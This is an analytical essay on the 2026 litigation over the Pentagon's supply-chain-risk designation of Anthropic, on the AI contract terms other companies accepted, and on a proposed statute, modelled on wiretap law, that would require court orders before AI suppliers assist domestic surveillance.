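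| Whose conduct counts | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Court | Federal trial court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
| Early ruling | Designation blocked, 26 March 2026 | Request to suspend it refused, 8 April 2026 |
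| Main ruling | Designation set aside, 27 August 2026 | Designation upheld by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked the first designation in March. SiliconANGLE's *Appeals court rejects Anthropic’s bid to block Pentagon blacklisting* (2026) quotes her rejecting the "Orwellian notion" that the statute lets officials brand an American company a potential adversary in this way. In August she gave final judgment for Anthropic on nearly every claim. By then the government had produced its records, and its whole justification was a four-page memo by Michael.

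Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. But the evidence showed that once Anthropic has delivered a model to the military, the company cannot change it, shut it down or see what users ask it. The Pentagon also tests each new version before using it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings people can't fully explain. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic. In his memo, Michael blamed this partly on the company's "increasingly hostile" comments to the press. Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, had denied it a hearing, and had misused the statute. She added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. She rejected only one of Anthropic's main claims, that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

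The D.C. Circuit had signalled a different view in April. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of courts managing the military's AI supply during a war. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", while Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson called the designation "a spectacular overreach".

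In September, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for himself and Rao that a supplier can be a risk under the 2018 law without any bad motive. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article from a technology trade group that supported Anthropic, explains his reasoning. He read "manipulate" as skilfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" as declining to grant it. On those definitions, Anthropic manipulates Claude whenever it trains the model to refuse a task. Katsas found it irrelevant that Anthropic couldn't alter a delivered model, because the military will need new versions and Anthropic shapes each one.

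Katsas also rejected the free-speech claim. In his view, the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for advocating AI regulation. The Pentagon gave the company no hearing before the ban, but he found this harmless because Anthropic made its case afterwards and lost, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

Henderson, whom President George H.W. Bush appointed, dissented on the meaning of the statute. She thought that "manipulate", listed after "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", covers only subversive acts carried out by deception. Anthropic had stated its limits openly, so it fell outside the definition. (The Clearinghouse's summary has her concluding the reverse, evidently by mistake.)

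Henderson's reading is more convincing. Under the majority's definition, the Pentagon could call almost any software company a risk, because almost all of them control how their next version will work and sell it under conditions. Katsas is right that an honest supplier can still leave the military without a tool it needs, but the usual response is to end the contract, which the Pentagon could have done without calling anyone a security threat. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) argues that Congress's statements about the threats it had in mind also count against the majority, which relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling.

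On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse expects it to grant the request because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). For now the second designation stands, so the military and its contractors cannot use Claude in the systems it covers, despite Lin's ruling.

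### What other companies accepted

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. It accepted "all lawful purposes" and published limits similar to Anthropic's, including on mass domestic surveillance and on directing autonomous weapons. OpenAI tied these limits to existing laws and Pentagon policies. It said the contract referred to those laws and policies as they stood at signing, so later changes would not loosen the terms. It also kept the models on its own cloud service, with its own safeguards running. After criticism, it added wording against intentional surveillance of Americans, including with data bought from brokers.

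Amodei told his staff that OpenAI's safeguards were "safety theater". He was a competitor who had just lost the business, but part of the criticism is fair. Writing the Pentagon's existing directive on autonomous weapons into a contract only preserves a weak rule. Hosting the models is a more useful safeguard, since it at least lets OpenAI see that something is running.

xAI accepted the "all lawful" standard for classified work with less public argument. Google reportedly signed similar terms in April. Its agreement reportedly states that its AI is not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without proper human oversight, but gives Google no power to veto lawful operations. Such a statement of intent would help a company explain itself to its staff, but it would be hard to enforce against the military.

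The General Services Administration, which runs the government's main purchasing catalogue, proposed in March 2026 to extend the principle to civilian agencies. Its draft clause would require suppliers to license their AI for any lawful government purpose, and would forbid the AI to refuse a task because of the supplier's own policies. A company could still object that a use was illegal, but it would have to argue this with an agency that had already decided the use was lawful. In the meantime, it could not refuse on the usual ground that the use violated its policies.

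The phrase "all lawful purposes" favors the customer, because both sides promise to obey the law but the customer's lawyers decide what it allows. Anthropic's two limits, by contrast, applied whether or not a use was lawful, so nobody had to win a legal argument before relying on them.

### The elected government and the unelected supplier

Supporters of the Pentagon think a company shouldn't decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) accepts that national security claims need judicial review, but objects to a critical supplier keeping control over lawful military uses, because commanders can't plan around that control. Katsas made a constitutional version of the argument, writing that the president and the defense secretary are responsible for balancing the risks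 of new technology (Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

Some of the Pentagon's evidence supports this worry. Michael testified that Anthropic had offered to consider exceptions if officials phoned to ask, an arrangement that would work poorly in a war. After American forces captured Venezuela's president in January 2026, an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's role. Amodei then assured the Pentagon that the company had no objection. Suppliers' decisions can affect a war. In 2022, for example, Musk declined Ukraine's request to activate his Starlink satellite service near Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. Many people who approve of Anthropic's limits would dislike Musk's decision.

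Anthropic doesn't dispute that the military makes military decisions, and the government was free to stop buying Claude. The case against the Pentagon concerns what it did after the refusal. Hegseth's announcement would have cut Anthropic off from any company with a military contract, even for work that had nothing to do with the military, and Lin found no authority for this in the statute. Although the government called Anthropic a threat, it also kept discussing the use of Mythos, Anthropic's newer model, with the company.

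Punishing one company also affects what the others will agree to. Henderson pointed out that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* reports that contractors may become more careful about publicising disputes with the department. That would be a serious loss, because Congress and the public learned what the Pentagon wanted from Anthropic only through the company's public dispute with it. If Anthropic had agreed privately, there would probably have been no bills to limit military AI in 2026.

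The two positions are compatible if the law separates choosing a supplier from punishing one. The government should be able to drop a company whose terms don't suit it, but it should need evidence of deception or sabotage before telling everyone else to drop the company too.

### What a telephone company has to ask for

Telephone companies have faced a version of this problem for decades. Under federal wiretap law, a company may help officials intercept calls only if it receives a court order, or a written certification from the attorney general or another authorised official that no court order is legally required. The law protects a company that has either document from lawsuits, but lets customers sue one that helps without them.

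Under the rule, companies don't have to judge whether a wiretap is wise, or even whether it is legal in every respect. They only have to ask for a document and keep it. The rule also makes a refusal easier to defend, since an executive who insists on the order is following a statute and can't easily be accused of imposing his politics.

Qwest relied on this reasoning when it turned down the NSA after September 2001. According to his lawyer, chief executive Joseph Nacchio asked what legal authority the agency had, and refused after learning that it didn't want to seek a court order. While defending himself against insider-trading charges, Nacchio later alleged that the NSA had withheld contracts because Qwest turned down an earlier request, in February 2001. The judge kept most of the classified evidence out of the trial, and a jury convicted him in 2007. No court has established whether the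 retaliation happened. The law gave Qwest grounds to refuse the NSA but didn't protect it from retaliation.

Other companies cooperated because they relied on letters from the government. According to a 2007 report by the Senate intelligence committee, the letters described the surveillance as authorised by the president and, in all but one case, as judged lawful by the attorney general. The exception cited the White House counsel's judgment instead, and dated from 2004, when the Justice Department's leaders had refused to approve the programme. A company reading that letter closely would have noticed that it did not cite the attorney general.

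Customers filed about 40 lawsuits against phone companies that had helped the government with warrantless surveillance. The Wiretap Act lets a court award $10,000 or more to each victim, so a class of one million customers could have claimed $10 billion. Congress ended the cases in 2008 by requiring judges to dismiss a suit if the attorney general certified that the company had received a written request describing the programme as authorised by the president and lawful. This protected companies that had been told the surveillance was legal, even if it wasn't. The same law stopped states from investigating them.

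The House passed the immunity by 293 votes to 129. The Senate voted 66 to 32 against removing it, then passed it by 69 to 28. The original rule was meant to make companies hesitate, and the 2008 immunity gives them less reason to check that a government request is properly authorized. Supporters of the immunity argued, reasonably, that the companies had acted on written assurances after a terrorist attack, and that they might hesitate in the next emergency if a court bankrupted them for it.

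Yahoo's case shows a better way to resolve doubts about whether a government order is lawful. In 2007 it refused secret orders to hand over users' messages and went to the surveillance court. The government threatened to fine it $250,000 a day. Yahoo lost there and on appeal in 2008, but it got a judge's decision before it handed over the messages. The public learned the details only in 2014.

### A similar duty for AI suppliers

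A statute modelled on the telephone rule might say:

> No company may knowingly supply, adapt or run an AI model for a federal agency to monitor or profile particular people in the United States unless the agency has given it a court order. In an emergency, a certificate signed by the attorney general is enough for seven days. The company must send a sealed copy of either document to Congress. No agency may penalise a company for asking for the document or for refusing to act without it.

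The hardest word in the rule is "knowingly". A telephone company runs the switch that a wiretap passes through, so it can hardly avoid learning about the wiretap. Anthropic supplies a model that the Pentagon or a contractor runs, and it can't see the prompts or the risk scores that the military version of Claude gives them. A company in that position could supply a surveillance programme for years without breaking the rule, and it would have an incentive to stay ignorant.

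Congress could limit the duty to refuse to work that the company can't do without knowing its purpose, such as retraining a model on an agency's files, building a tool for ranking people or sending engineers to install it. It could also require the agency to declare its intended uses before delivery, with a penalty for a false declaration. Neither measure would reveal that an agency had used an ordinary model for a forbidden purpose. Full logs would, but a supplier that could read every prompt would learn the military's secrets, and its chief executive would gain some of the privileged access that a law against coups should prevent. It is safer for an outside evaluator to hold the logs.

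| How the agency gets the model | What the supplier can see | What the duty could reach |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier runs it on its own servers | Potentially every request | Most uses, at some cost to secrecy |
| The supplier delivers a copy for the government's systems | The contract and any custom work | Declared uses and custom work |
| The agency downloads an open-weight model | Nothing | Only contractors who install or adapt it |
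| The agency builds its own | Nothing, as there is no outside supplier | Nothing; the law has to bind officials |

An AI company's lawyers are poorly placed to judge whether a government use is legal. They seldom know the facts of a classified operation, and they might refuse lawful work out of caution or accept anything for fear of losing contracts. The telephone rule avoids this by leaving the decision to a judge, who issues an order, or a named official, who signs a certificate. The 2004 letter suggests that a certificate is too weak for anything but emergencies. A court order is better for profiling people at home, and a company that doubts an order should be able to challenge it, as Yahoo did. No court approves military operations abroad in advance, so there an AI system that refuses plainly illegal orders would do more to prevent unlawful use than a legal duty on the company that made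 it.

The Defense Production Act could defeat a requirement that AI companies refuse unlawful government uses. It lets a president require companies to accept defense orders and put them ahead of other work. The rules under the act let a company reject an order if the buyer won't accept its regular terms of sale or if the company doesn't supply the requested item. Anthropic could have argued that its two limits were regular terms and that an unrestricted Claude was a product it didn't sell. No court has ruled on either argument. The act also protects companies from liability for what they do to comply with an order, so a willing company could ask to be compelled and then blame the government. A statute would have to state that no order under the act can require AI work without the required court order. Most of the act expires unless Congress renews it every few years, so Congress could add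 this provision during a renewal.

Open-weight models would be a larger gap in a duty to refuse, because their developers don't know who has downloaded them. The best of them trail the leading commercial models by some months, but noting from a voter's file that she attended a protest doesn't require the best model. The duty would therefore be weakest for mass profiling, which is already cheap, and would matter more for work that needs the strongest systems, such as finding security holes in military networks. An agency with its own engineers could also adapt an open model without a contractor, and then only the limits on officials and data would apply.

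Even a perfectly drafted duty to refuse unlawful government uses would not have protected Anthropic. Its limit on autonomous weapons covered uses that the Pentagon considered lawful, and the draft statute bars penalties only for refusing surveillance without a court order. Protecting a company's openly stated limits would take a separate amendment to the 2018 law, which could be one sentence saying that a contract restriction a supplier has disclosed is not by itself a supply-chain risk. A second sentence could require a hearing before the government excludes any American company, unless officials show a judge why they can't wait.

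### Whether Congress would pass either

The amendment against retaliation has the better chance. Those who filed briefs for Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit included the libertarian Cato Institute, the Foundation for American Innovation, the American Civil Liberties Union, several technology trade associations, retired senior officers, and employees of OpenAI and Google. Few proposals in AI policy have support that broad. Former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians have since backed the request for a rehearing, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*.

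Republicans would have a reason to vote for the amendment if they thought about the next president. On Katsas's reading, a Democratic defense secretary could declare Musk's SpaceX a supply-chain risk over its contract terms without proof of bad faith. But Trump has called Anthropic a "radical left" company, so a bill in 2027 would look like a favour to the company. The amendment would be more likely to pass as part of the defense bill, with wording that covers all contractors and doesn't mention AI.

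A duty to demand a court order would split that coalition. Trade associations that want freedom to set their own terms don't want new liability, and companies that have already accepted "all lawful purposes" would be the first to face it. The telephone law suggests a bargain they might accept, in which a company that obtains the required document is immune from suit. Congress would grant this immunity in advance to companies that follow the rule, whereas in 2008 it granted immunity retroactively to telephone companies whose customers had accused them of breaking it. Trump would still have strong reason to veto the bill, since it would restrict his agencies through their suppliers. Congress may also feel less pressure to act if the D.C. Circuit grants a rehearing and rules for Anthropic.
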